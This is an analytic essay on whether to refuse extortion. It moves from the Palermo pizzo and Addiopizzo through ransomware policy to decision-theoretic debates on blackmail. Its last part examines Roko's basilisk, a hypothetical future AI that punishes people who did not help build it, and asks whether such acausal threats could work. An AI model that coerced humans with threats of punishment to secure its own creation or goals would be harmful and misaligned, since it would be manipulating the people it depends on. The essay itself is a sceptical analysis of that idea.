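In Palermo, the Sicilian Mafia has long demanded protection money, or *pizzo*, from local businesses. In January 1991 the factory owner Libero Grassi published an open letter to his "Dear Extortionist" in the newspaper Giornale di Sicilia, saying he would not pay. The Mafia murdered him on August 29 of that year.

Grassi had made his policy public and unmistakable, as the simple argument for refusal recommends. This might have protected him if only his own payments had been at stake. But every other business owner in the city could read the letter, and sparing him would have shown them that they could refuse too. The publicity made his refusal credible, but it also meant that many people would hear of his murder.

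Since 2004, Addiopizzo ("goodbye, pizzo") has organised businesses to refuse payment together. Addiopizzo's *What We Do* describes its main strategy as "critical consumption", in which customers choose to buy from businesses that refuse to pay. The campaign's slogan is *Pago chi non paga* ("I pay those who don't pay"). The organisation also gives free help to extortion victims.

Gunnarson's *Changing the Game* reports that the movement has mobilised about 800 firms and 10,000 citizens. It treats Palermo as a critical case because the strong presence of organised crime makes it hard for businesses there to act together. Mixer Planet, an Italian trade publication, also puts the number of businesses at more than 800, and says that Addiopizzo and a partner organisation named after Grassi have helped over 200 owners who faced intimidation or demands.

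The movement's effect on extortion is harder to measure. In *Social change and anti-mafia movements*, Scaglione compared a map of known extortion in Palermo between 2004 and 2015 with a map of Addiopizzo's members. The pattern varied widely between districts, but Scaglione acknowledges that the data are problematic. Victims who pay quietly are hard to count, so a district with little recorded extortion might have few extortionists or very obedient victims.

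Addiopizzo itself says that many businesses still pay. In January 2026, thirty-five years after Grassi's letter, it helped organise a university meeting on who pays and why, described in its *Extortion in Palermo* (2026). In December 2025, it had campaigned in the Noce neighbourhood for business owners to report extortion together. In a trial over extortion there, it joined the case alongside a building contractor and one of his workers who had resisted the demands.

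There is less evidence about whether members are safe. Mafia News' *The 31st Anniversary of the Assassination of Libero Grassi* (2022) quotes a claim that Cosa Nostra now fears people who report extortion. The claim was made at a conference held by Addiopizzo and Grassi's family, and came without figures. To test it, researchers would have to compare attacks on members with attacks on similar businesses that refused alone. Even that comparison could mislead, because owners who already felt fairly safe might have been the most likely to join.

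If members are safer, it is probably because punishing them has become riskier, not because so few people pay that extortion is no longer worthwhile. Grassi's murderers could hope to frighten an isolated city into silence, while someone who attacks a member today faces an organisation with lawyers, publicity and witnesses. Mixer Planet credits progress against the racket mostly to the police and the courts, and less to the change in public attitudes.

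Suppose punishing a refuser gives Alice a 10% chance of losing $50,000 to the courts. Each punishment now costs her $5,500 on average instead of $500, and her break-even rate rises from 33% to 85%. But if only some targets have this protection, she can leave them alone and keep threatening the rest. Addiopizzo could therefore protect its members without ending extortion in Palermo.

### Pledges that wait for enough people

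Someone who joins a movement early takes the largest risk. A conditional pledge removes much of that risk because it binds nobody until enough people have signed.

Suppose Alice's thousand targets can sign a pledge to refuse, which takes effect only if at least 667 sign, just enough to make her threat unprofitable. If too few sign, everyone remains free to pay, and the signers have lost nothing. If you are the 667th, your signature saves you $1,000. If 667 others have already signed, Alice makes no threat and you lose nothing by signing as well. So signing never leaves you worse off and sometimes helps.

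For this to work, Alice must see the result before she commits herself, and the people who sign must keep their word. Organisers must also estimate her break-even rate correctly. If the threshold were 500 and only 500 people signed, Alice would ruin all 500 and still profit. Asking for 750 signatures would be safer, because up to 83 signers could break their word before the threat became profitable.

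A conditional pledge doesn't solve the problem of the prosecutor's public list, because the person at the top still needs some other reason to sign. And if signing has any downside, people may again prefer to let others do it.

Governments' joint promise on ransomware lacks these safeguards. In 2023, 40 members of the international Counter Ransomware Initiative agreed that relevant institutions under their governments wouldn't pay ransoms. The statement, which the Home Office describes as non-binding, doesn't cover most private companies, so they can still pay.

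### Paying the people who get punished

A compensation fund can persuade people to refuse even if they expect to be punished. Bob loses $9,000 more by refusing and being ruined than by paying, so a fund that promised him slightly more than $9,000 would make refusal the better choice whatever his neighbours did.

To stop Alice's threat against a thousand people, the fund would have to make this promise to 667 of them, a total commitment of about $6 million. If Alice believed the promise, she would make no threat and the fund would pay nothing. But if she had already bound herself to punish everyone who refused, the fund would owe the full amount. A fund with only $90,000 could compensate ten people, so everyone else would have good reason to doubt its promise.

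Money also can't repair every kind of harm. A fund can pay to rebuild a burned shop or buy new computers, but it couldn't have helped Grassi. A fund may also attract false claims or make people careless about protecting themselves.

Insurance can make it cheaper to pay a ransom or cheaper to refuse, depending on whether it reimburses the ransom or covers the damage from refusing. *Four Myths About Ransoms* notes that Britain has banned its insurers from reimbursing ransom payments to terrorists. Alongside its planned ban on ransomware payments, the British government is setting aside £90 million to give smaller businesses expert help with defending themselves and responding to attacks. The money won't compensate hospitals or power companies for losses that paying might have prevented.

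### Customers who reward refusers

Addiopizzo's customers reward businesses for refusing, whether or not anyone punishes them. Suppose Bob has a shop, and refusing would bring him an extra $2,000 in profit if Alice leaves him alone. He should then refuse if he is at least 75% sure of escaping punishment, instead of the 90% he needed before.

Rewarding refusal with extra custom requires a public list of the businesses that refuse, enough customers who care, and some check that the businesses aren't secretly paying. The reward can't protect someone who is certain to be punished, because a burned-down shop can't serve the extra customers. The method suits a neighbourhood café better than a hostage, who has no customers, or a hospital, since few patients choose one by its ransomware policy.

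### Making it illegal to pay

A ban on paying can cover people who would never volunteer for a pledge. It adds a penalty to the cost of giving in. If Bob is certain that Alice will ruin him for refusing, he will obey the ban only if the expected penalty for paying is more than $9,000. If he has a 30% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than $30,000.

If ransom payments are banned, companies fighting for survival may still pay in secret. Coveware expects a national ban in the United States to create a large illegal market in payment services overnight and to discourage victims from reporting attacks. In a statement quoted by Coveware, the FBI warned that criminals could then blackmail companies again over the illegal payment itself.

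Exceptions for desperate cases would reduce the harm to victims but weaken the ban. In Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges*, the security executive Jason Kikta warns that waivers would show criminals where the "soft underbelly" is. Another expert in the article expects attackers to test any ban by targeting the victims least able to withstand an interruption, such as small businesses and essential services.

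A government therefore has to keep enforcing the ban on paying until criminals learn that it is real. If it gives way after the first hospital closes, that hospital will have closed for nothing, and attackers will have learned that enough pressure works.

### Police protection

Police can make refusal safer by guarding the people who refuse, and make punishing them riskier by arresting whoever does it. This works best when the police can reach the blackmailer, as in Palermo. But most ransomware criminals who attack Britain are in Russia or other places that don't routinely cooperate with British police, and ISIS held its hostages in a war zone.

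Police can act against criminals even from a distance. After they disrupted LockBit, many of the criminals who used its software earned nothing from it, according to the Home Office. But such investigations take years and depend on evidence from victims. Coveware estimated in early 2024 that nearly all its clients notified the police of an attack when it happened, but fewer than 10% kept helping when investigators contacted them months or years later. By then, the help mostly benefits future victims, while the company helping bears the cost.

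## Whether one person's refusal can count for many

Pledges, funds and bans work by changing what other people do. Some decision theorists think Bob may not need them, because he can infer from his own decision what many of his neighbours will do. If they reason as he does, they will probably reach the same conclusion, so he should choose as though he were choosing for all of them. The earlier estimate of how likely a refusal must be to tip the balance ignored this by assuming that one person's policy doesn't affect anyone else's.

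### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In *Sanity and Survival*, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes an experiment he ran for a magazine column in 1983. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to decide, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect. That single choice applied in a separate prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each game, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned $5, and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected, but whatever the others did, each person would earn more by defecting.

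Hofstadter thought that perfectly rational people would cooperate. A valid argument should convince every rational person, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The children's answers are correlated, meaning that they tend to match because the children reason similarly, even though neither answer causes the other. So either all twenty people will cooperate or all twenty will defect, and each of them would rather all cooperate. Hofstadter called people superrational if they reason like this and rely on one another to do so.

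Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Even the cooperators disappointed him, because they had the wrong reasons. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international magazine to name him as a defector. Another friend, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed the others felt the same, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He was almost exactly right, but he defected because he would earn about three times as much. Buresh used his own leanings to predict what the others would do, but he didn't treat his final decision as evidence about theirs.

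Alice's targets have an easier problem because they are in an assurance game, where nobody wants to be the only one who gives in. But Hofstadter found that similar reasoning can go wrong in such games too. In one example, twenty people sit strapped to revolvers, each with a button. Anyone who presses the button has a 10% chance of dying. If *N* people refrain, each of them has a 1 in *N*² chance of dying, so refraining is safer as long as at least three others do it. If everybody refrains, the risk is only 1 in 400. But someone who slightly doubts the others will realise that they probably have the same doubt, which is a reason to doubt them more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt", and thought that clever people would fall into it faster. People who reason alike may therefore all give in.

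### Choosing for everyone who reasons as you do

Functional decision theory turns Hofstadter's idea into a rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a prisoner's dilemma between two people who know that they reason in exactly the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A follower of causal decision theory treats the other person's choice as fixed and defects. A follower of functional decision theory asks what the reasoning they share should conclude, sees that the other person will reach the same conclusion, and cooperates.

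Not every correlation counts. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an imaginary world in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smokers there get cancer more often, but quitting wouldn't protect anyone, because the lesion is neither a copy nor a prediction of the smoker's reasoning. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) also build the theory on the relation missing here, which they call subjunctive dependence. It holds between things that carry out the same decision function.

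*On Functional Decision Theory* points out that functional decision theory goes far beyond caring about your own reputation. You have to consider what would happen if the theory recommended refusal to everyone who follows it. If 400 of Alice's targets run Bob's decision procedure on the same facts, he must compare 400 refusals with 400 payments. Updateless decision theory can also treat the targets together, by looking for the best policy for all 400.

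### How many people must decide alike

Let *s* be the share of the targets, including you, who will refuse if you refuse and give in if you give in. Let *f* be the share of the remaining targets who give in whatever your group does. If your group refuses, the share of all targets who pay is (1 − *s*)*f*. The threat stops being profitable when this falls below the break-even rate, *b*:

(1 − *s*)*f* < *b*

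which means

*s* > 1 − *b*/*f*

When Alice demands $1,000, her break-even rate is one third. If 90% of the others would pay, *s* must exceed 1 − 0.333/0.9, or about 63%. In a town of 1,000, the group would need at least 630 people, including you. If Alice demands $9,000, her break-even rate is only about 5%, and the group must be much larger.

| Share of the others who give in | Group needed if she demands $1,000 | Group needed if she demands $9,000 |
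|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 95% |
| 90% | 63% | 94% |
| 75% | 56% | 93% |
| 50% | 33% | 89% |
| 35% | 5% | 85% |

So a small group can be decisive only when the others already come close to defeating the threat by themselves.

Even when other people decide as you do, refusing is in your own interest only if you are more than 90% sure that it will stop the threat. Whether it does now depends on how many people decide as you do, rather than on a tie.

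For people who care about everyone's losses, correlation makes a failed refusal much worse. Suppose you are one of 400 people who decide alike, and either 55% or 90% of the other 600 will give in. At 55%, 330 people pay, so your group's refusal stops the threat and saves the town $3.43 million. At 90%, 540 people pay, Alice goes ahead, and your group loses an extra $3.6 million. Even a perfect altruist should refuse only if the lower rate is slightly more likely than the higher one. The lone altruist discussed earlier needed just a 0.13% chance of success, because a lone refusal puts only one fortune at risk.

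### Ten people among a thousand

In the discussion of *Blackmail, continued*, one reader suggested that updateless agents would naturally form a fund against blackmail and make their membership known. The reply was that this works only if such agents are a significant part of the population.

In the earlier example, there are only ten updateless agents among 1,000 followers of causal decision theory. Suppose that 900 of the others would pay. Alice makes $860,000 if the ten pay and $845,000 if they refuse, so she goes ahead either way. By refusing, they cost her $15,000 and themselves an extra $90,000. Their choice would determine whether the threat is profitable only if between 327 and 336 of the other 1,000 would pay. If all 1,000 would pay, it would take about 2,000 updateless agents to make the threat unprofitable.

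Another reader made the more general point that the more followers of causal decision theory a group contains, the weaker an updateless agent's reason to refuse and the stronger the blackmailer's reason to make the threat. Alice's incentive changes gradually, because each payer she loses costs her $1,500, but her targets' incentive changes suddenly. In the town where 90% of the others pay, a group of 629 refusers loses everything, while a group of 630 loses nothing.

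The same reader thought that updateless agents should spend money to get other people to refuse, starting with those for whom refusing costs least. If there are 400 updateless agents and 600 other people, 540 of whom would pay, the agents need 207 of those payers to refuse instead. Promising each of the 207 $9,000 in compensation would cost about $1.9 million, or $4,700 per agent. The agents have that much, but Alice can destroy their fortunes too, so they would have to put the money beyond her reach before anyone would believe the promise.

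### How could anyone know who decides alike?

Bob can't see how his neighbours reason, and what they say about blackmail is a poor guide to their reasoning. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 agree that one should never give in. If 400 of them follow causal decision theory, they may mean only that it is good to have a reputation for refusing. Once Alice's message arrives and she has bound herself to punish anyone who refuses, under their theory they should pay. Adding the 300 who never agreed gives 700 payers.

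People can also refuse for reasons unrelated to Bob's. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests that a proud person who would rather bring a blackmailer down than submit will refuse even under causal decision theory. Such people make the threat less profitable, but they would refuse whatever Bob concluded. They belong with the others, where they lower *f*, because counting them in *s* would exaggerate how much depends on his decision. Conversely, two people with the same decision procedure may act differently because one has children to support or expects more of the neighbours to pay.

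There may be no definite answer to who shares a procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the minus sign means the same in both places, the two machines compute different things. If it marks positive numbers abroad, they compute the same thing and write it differently. MacAskill thinks no further fact settles which description is right.

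MacAskill also asks about predictions that don't involve copying anyone's reasoning. A predictor might know that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replied that such a pattern could have a relevant cause. Perhaps 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and the tale explains your choice. If you imagine yourself choosing differently, you should then imagine those 10% choosing differently too, though this may be too few to change the prediction. A link to 10% of Alice's targets would likewise be too weak unless slightly over a third of the others were going to pay.

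Explaining the argument doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. In the column that set out superrationality, Hofstadter announced a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the number of entries. Readers could enter as many times as they liked. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. Each of them should have rolled an imaginary die with about 6,667 sides and entered once only if it came up right, so that one or two entries arrived. More than 2,000 postcards and letters came instead, some claiming so many entries that the prize shrank to practically nothing. A few readers wrote to say that they had rolled and stayed out, but others may have done so without writing, so the experiment can't show what share were superrational. Money was also a weak motive, since most people had little chance of winning much. Still, the argument's publication isn't enough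 evidence for anyone who hopes for 63%.

### When the threat has already arrived

So far Bob has been choosing a policy in advance. Schwarz's main objection to functional decision theory concerns someone who has already received the blackmailer's message. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and paying $1 once will keep it secret. The theory can tell you to refuse, because the blackmailer probably wouldn't have approached someone who refuses. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the blackmailer has already approached you: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He assumes that the blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and that nobody will ever blackmail you again, so refusing doesn't help your reputation.

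One reader replied that if the blackmailer never made mistakes, a person who was going to refuse would never receive the message, so the case couldn't arise. This doesn't answer Schwarz, who had allowed for mistakes. Another reader pointed out that functional decision theory sometimes recommends paying a blackmailer who makes mistakes. If the demand is $1 and the harm would be $100,000, the theory recommends refusing only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens refusers less than once in 100,000 times. Schwarz agreed that the theory might recommend paying in some cases, but his objection needs only one case where the blackmailer is reliable enough that the theory recommends refusing, even though refusing leads to ruin.

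A third reply, from a discussion on Less Wrong, is that the blackmailer may have to imagine you reading the message to predict what you'll do, so you can't assume you are the real person rather than the imagined one. If you are the imagined one, your refusal prevents the real message. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

MacAskill's example is more extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she foresaw that you would take the right box. If she had foreseen that you would take the left one, she would not have put a bomb in it. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory implies that you should take the box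 with the bomb, because people with that policy almost always find an empty box and save $100. He thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the best one.

Demski replied that we should judge a policy by its chances before anyone looks in the boxes. A person who takes the bomb is like a gambler who accepted a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour and lost. The loss doesn't show that the bet was foolish. This is a good defence of the policy, but MacAskill and Schwarz are asking about the act. The person who sees the bomb can still avoid it, whereas a gambler who has lost usually can't take back the bet.

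One participant sympathetic to updateless decision theory conceded that a version of the bomb argument works for humans. If the predictor's simulation of you also sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Someone who cares only about their own life will still pay the $100, since a simulation loses nothing by paying. Updateless decision theory can't represent that kind of selfishness, because it makes you care about your copies as much as yourself. The participant thought this might matter less for an artificial agent, which needn't have selfish values.

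MacAskill suggests judging people and acts separately. It may be best to be someone who refuses blackmail, and also best to pay once a threat has arrived. Schwarz takes a similar view in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He is sympathetic to the idea that a perfectly rational agent would be able to bind its future self. Such an agent might refuse, but it would be carrying out an old plan, without making a decision.

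Schwarz adds that binding yourself in advance is good only if you know what you will face. His example reverses Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor gives a million dollars to people who would leave a smaller sum behind. In the reversed version, the predictor gives the million to people who would take the smaller sum in the original puzzle. A reader objected that such predictors are rare, while other people often reward us for being trustworthy. That seems right about the predictors, but blackmailers who make examples of people who refuse are common enough, and they also punish a disposition that is useful elsewhere.

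### Why a group makes the objection stronger

Demski's defence works only if the policy of refusing makes the threat much less likely, so that the few people who suffer from the policy are merely unlucky. Bob would lose ten times as much by refusing as by paying, so refusing is the better policy for him only if it makes the threat at least ten times less likely.

Suppose that Alice goes ahead by mistake in 1% of the cases where she would do better to stay quiet.

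| Bob's situation | Chance of a threat if he would pay | Chance of a threat if he would refuse | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is her only target | 100% | 1% | $1,000 | $100 |
| He is one of 1,000, and 600 others pay regardless | 100% | 100% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| He is one of 400 who decide alike, and 90% of the rest pay | 100% | 100% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
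| He is one of 650 who decide alike, and 90% of the rest pay | 100% | 1% | $1,000 | $100 |

In the first and last rows, a defender of refusal can tell Bob that refusing was a good bet even if he loses it. In the middle two rows, it was a bad bet from the start, because Alice was going to threaten him whatever his policy. The objection that he can no longer avoid the threat therefore applies even before she makes it.

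This is a strong objection to refusing every threat on principle, but updateless decision theory doesn't require that. It recommends whichever policy looks best in advance, which in the middle two rows is to pay. Schwarz, MacAskill and Demski would all advise a selfish Bob to pay in those rows. In the first and last rows, they still disagree about what he should do if Alice makes one of her rare mistakes.

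### Giving in some of the time

Mikhail Samin has proposed a compromise between always refusing and always giving in, based on Yudkowsky's idea about unfair offers. Suppose someone has to divide $10 with you, and you both get nothing if you reject the offer. You think $5 each is fair, but they offer you only $4. You would then accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they would have done better to make a fair offer, but you still get $4 most of the time.

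Threats work in the same way. If Bob gives in with a probability just below Alice's break-even rate of one third, she can't expect to profit by threatening him. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refused. If Alice might threaten him whatever his policy, always refusing is better than always paying when the chance of that is below 10%, and randomising is better than always paying when it is below about 14%.

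Samin's critics pointed out that many dangers don't respond to incentives. It would be absurd not to swerve if a boulder rolled towards your car, and you would also swerve for a charging animal that can't model your thoughts. But if people give way to boulders, a blackmailer has a reason to become as much like one as possible, for instance by sending a representative with no authority to negotiate. Samin answers that the boulder's origin matters, so you should swerve for a natural one but treat one that somebody set rolling to make you swerve as a threat.

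That distinction is sensible, but Bob may not be able to tell which kind he is facing. Another objection is that Bob and Alice each want a policy that ignores the other's commitments, so that the other will give up. Samin's rule specifies how Bob should respond, but it doesn't show that Alice must be the one to adapt.

In a group, one person choosing at random whether to pay fails for the same reason as one person refusing, which is that it barely reduces the blackmailer's profit. Suppose 600 of Alice's 1,000 targets would pay, and Bob, one of the 600, decides instead to pay with a probability of one third. Her expected profit falls from $400,000 to $399,000, so she still goes ahead, and his expected loss rises from $1,000 to $7,000.

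If each of the 1,000 people rolled dice to decide whether to pay, with a 32% chance of giving in, Alice would expect to lose $20,000 and would leave them alone. This works only if they roll after she has decided whether to blackmail them. If she could see the results first, she would find enough payers to make a profit almost one time in five.

If only some of the targets randomise, the others use up part of what the group can safely pay. With a share *s* giving in at rate *r* and the rest at rate *f*, the threat is unprofitable when

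*sr* + (1 − *s*)*f* < *b*

If 90% of the rest pay, a group of 80% can safely give in about 19% of the time, and a group of 70% only 9% of the time. At 63%, the group must always refuse, and below that even always refusing isn't enough. Randomising can therefore make refusal less harmful to a group that is already large enough, but it can't make up for a group being too small.

### Must an updateless agent sometimes give in?

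Armstrong claimed that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in, which seems right for a selfish agent facing the kind of threat he described. If Alice punishes everyone who refuses, can't or won't make exceptions, and has plenty of people who will pay, a few updateless agents lose more by refusing than by paying, and their refusal doesn't prevent any blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that their agents resist extortion doesn't contradict this, because their example has one blackmailer who decides whether to make a threat by predicting how one target will respond.

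"Must" is too strong for agents who care about other people. A lone altruist may refuse even when success is unlikely, because stopping the threat would save so many others. "Must" is also too strong for a selfish agent who is more than 90% sure that enough other people decide the same way.

Giving in also has a disadvantage that the calculation for a single threat leaves out. If Bob's policy is to refuse unless too many others will pay, Alice gains by convincing him that they will. She could exaggerate the number of payers or hide the refusals. Suppose 650 people share his policy and 315 others would pay. Her threat is unprofitable as long as the 650 refuse. But if she persuades them all that enough others will pay to make the threat profitable whatever they do, they pay too, and she collects from 965 people. Bob therefore needs evidence about his neighbours that doesn't come from Alice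 before he gives in.

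## Whether a future agent would punish those who ignored its threat

In 2010, a member of Less Wrong described a blackmailer that, unlike Alice, couldn't tell its targets what it wanted, because nobody had built it yet. People now call the idea Roko's basilisk, after the member's username and a mythical reptile that kills with a glance. It is the best-known example of acausal blackmail, a supposed threat from an agent that its target can't communicate with. Such a threat can work only if the agent and its target each reason about what the other will do.

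Ignoring a future agent's threat may not protect you if the threat covers everyone who hears of it, just as refusing to pay may not protect Bob in a town full of people who pay. The usual advice to ignore the threat relies on the same reasoning that leads Bob to refuse when he is Alice's only target.

### What Roko argued

Roko's post of July 23, 2010 was about an AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Less Wrong, hoped people would build. It would be far more intelligent than any human, and its goals would be an idealised version of humanity's own. Such an AI could save many lives, so it would want to have existed sooner. RationalWiki, a website critical of Less Wrong, notes in its article *Roko's basilisk* that more than 150,000 people die every day.

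Roko suggested that the AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about dangers to humanity's survival but did not give all their spare income to reducing them. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to give more. Roko thought that people who had considered the argument were especially at risk, because they could better predict the AI's reasoning. The AI would not punish people who had never thought about the problem.

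Less Wrong's wiki explains how a threat could come from an agent that doesn't exist yet. To put its example in terms of Alice and Bob, suppose Alice is a computer program that nobody will run until after Bob has chosen whether to leave her money. Her code makes her do things he likes if he did and things he dislikes if he didn't. Bob has read the code, so she doesn't need to send him a message.

If Alice followed causal decision theory, Bob could tell from the code that she wouldn't bother to punish a choice he had already made. But under timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, she might treat Bob's prediction and her own decision as results of the same reasoning, which would give her a reason to be a program that punishes.

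Roko concluded that people should avoid building an AI of this kind, but many later accounts present his argument as an appeal for money. Rob Bensinger corrected these accounts in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). When a reader objected that threats of torture would send a mob to storm the institute working on such an AI, Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks."

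Roko also proposed a way for donors to escape punishment. A donor could buy a lottery ticket and resolve to give away any winnings. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the donor would win.

### How a ban made the argument famous

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post within hours and banned the topic from the site for about five years. Most of those who commented had rejected the argument, but Yudkowsky's reaction led outsiders to conclude that Less Wrong's members must believe it.

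In 2014, Yudkowsky said he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had feared that some variation on it might be. He thought nobody could benefit from reading about such an argument, so he saw no reason to leave the post up. He was also angry that someone had publicly posted an idea they believed would endanger its readers. Readers of Bensinger's article still disagreed about how worried Yudkowsky had been. One guessed that he gave some version of the argument a 10% chance of working, while another would have been surprised if he gave even a 5% chance that a quick fix would make it work.

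Bensinger thought the ban was a mistake whether or not the argument was dangerous. If it was, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If it wasn't, a ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information.

### Why ignoring the threat might not protect you

In his angry 2010 comment, Yudkowsky also answered the argument by saying that people should "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". An agent that can predict you will ignore its threat gains nothing by making it. In a 2014 Slate article that Less Wrong's wiki quotes, David Auerbach similarly concluded that the basilisk is no threat to anyone who rejects the theories behind it.

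This would be a good answer if the agent were interested in only one person. The objection to it has three premises:

1. The threat covers everyone who hears the argument.
2. Enough other people will help that the agent will exist whatever you do.
3. The agent will punish people for what they did, even those whom the threat could never have moved.

If all three are true, ignoring the threat doesn't protect you, just as refusing to pay doesn't protect Bob when 600 of his neighbours are going to pay.

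In *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a Less Wrong user applies a similar objection to copies of a single person. The user imagines an alien in another branch of reality who has a superintelligence simulate huge numbers of people like you. The user thinks some of your copies will give in however firmly you resolve to ignore the alien, so the threat is probably at least slightly profitable.

This overlooks the cost of punishing all the copies that refuse. If one target in a hundred paid, Alice would collect $1,000 and spend $49,500 on punishments. She would profit only if ruining someone cost her about $10 or less.

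The basilisk also differs from Alice in that the people who give in to it help to create it, whereas Alice exists whether or not anyone pays her. If everyone ignored the idea, there would be no agent to punish them.

The basilisk is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what a worried reader compared it to on Less Wrong in April 2026. If you were sure that nobody else would help, you would have no reason to spend money on an agent that would never exist. People would have a reason to help only if they expected others to, like subjects who obey a ruler because they fear each other.

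Helping also puts other people in danger. Suppose a million others would ignore the threat, and your help would raise the agent's chance of existing by one in a million. If the agent punishes everyone who ignored it, your help adds one expected punishment among those people and spares you at most one. Someone who counts everyone's losses equally would therefore have no reason to help, even if all three premises were true.

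### Would enough people help?

The worried reader had earlier asked other users for a convincing reason to stop worrying. One reply was that people would face the dilemma only if they had first agreed to build AIs that punish rather than any other kind. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, especially since almost nobody wants the result.

The worried reader answered that the builders needn't intend it. Nearly any AI with goals would be better able to achieve them if it existed, so an AI built for an ordinary purpose might still wish people had created it sooner.

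This makes the second premise more plausible, since many people are already trying to build very capable AI for profit or out of curiosity. But it also weakens the agent's reason to make a threat. If Alice's neighbours were going to give her $1,000 each anyway, she would gain nothing by threatening them. Likewise, the agent gains only from threatening people who wouldn't otherwise help, so the threat adds less as it becomes more certain that others will build the agent for their own reasons.

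The threat could still make the agent arrive sooner, which was the threat's purpose in Roko's scenario, but there is little sign that it has. Bensinger noticed that articles describing the basilisk as a way to raise money never gave an example of anyone doing so. A reader replying to *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another Less Wrong post, thought that nobody changes how much they invest in AI because of acausal blackmail, since human psychology can't process it. The same reader had met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for their work on it, but neither had got the idea from Roko.

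The threat could even delay the agent's creation. Roko presented the threat as a reason to build something else, and the reader who warned of a mob expected most people to react the same way. An agent deciding whether to punish would have to weigh the support it lost through the threat against the support it gained.

### Rival agents could make opposite demands

Another reply was that two possible AIs might be rivals. If one would punish you for failing to help it, the other might punish you for helping its rival. A third might punish you for wasting time on the question, and a fourth might reward you for it. Critics of Pascal's wager make a similar point. Pascal argued that believing in God is prudent because unbelief might bring eternal punishment, and critics reply that some other god might punish you for that belief.

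One reader of Bensinger's article imagined the rivals bidding for support. An agent that promised rewards as well as punishments would attract more help than one that only threatened punishment. Another could offer the same terms for a single payment of $1,000,000, and others could cut the price to $1,000 or one cent. If people also preferred a world with less suffering, an agent that promised only rewards would win. Someone replied that agents can promise anything without keeping their word, so the agent that lied best might win.

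The worried reader replied that these possible agents aren't equally likely. We have some reason to expect an AI that wants to exist, and much less reason to expect one that punishes people for helping it. Far more people have heard of the simple version of the threat than of any rival version. The reader compared this to playing chess against a computer, where you can expect it to protect its queen over a pawn even though you can't predict its exact moves.

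The other user didn't accept the comparison to chess. People have a good theory of chess and a lot of experience with it, but they have neither for the decisions of a superintelligence. How well known a threat is among humans also has very little to do with which AI they build.

The worried reader was right that not knowing two probabilities doesn't make them equal. If the punishment is severe enough, even a small difference between them could matter. *Is acausal extortion possible?* adds that agents with different goals may still want some of the same things, so their demands needn't be random. The existence of rivals therefore doesn't prove that the dangers of helping an agent and of ignoring it cancel out.

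But obeying requires knowing what the agent wants, and believers in the threat disagree about this. Roko's AI would have punished people for giving too little to efforts to protect humanity. The worried reader concluded that a rational person would speed up AI progress, and might even give up AI safety research. Obeying one version could therefore mean disobeying the other.

### After the agent exists, it has nobody left to impress

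Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that the most blatant obstacle to such a threat is that the agent would gain nothing by carrying it out. By the time the agent exists, everyone who was going to help create it will have done so, and punishing the others would only use up resources.

To scare other targets who are watching, ordinary blackmailers punish people who refuse. The basilisk's targets have to decide before it exists, so they can't wait to see whether it punishes anyone. It is like Selten's chain store in the last town, with no later rivals to scare off. If it wanted to frighten the people alive once it exists, it could threaten them directly, which would be ordinary blackmail.

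A reader replying to *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggested that the agent might punish people because it fears that a still later agent would punish it for failing to. But the last agent in such a series would have nobody to fear, so it wouldn't punish the one before it, which would then have no reason to punish either.

A more serious exception is an agent whose policy is fixed and predictable in advance. Suppose it follows the policy that would have looked best before anyone built it. If a policy of punishing made people more likely to build it, it might carry out the punishment even though doing so could no longer benefit it. Yudkowsky accepted that rejecting causal decision theory weakens his first argument. People who think rational agents can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma can't dismiss the threat just because the future doesn't cause the past.

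The resources needed to punish people may not be a strong deterrent either. The worried reader pointed out that the agent could punish only in a small, randomly chosen share of the possible worlds in which it exists. If the agent had enormous resources, this might use very little of them. Whether it would punish then depends mainly on whether a policy of really punishing would have brought it more help than a policy of pretending it would.

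### Why a bluff would be cheaper

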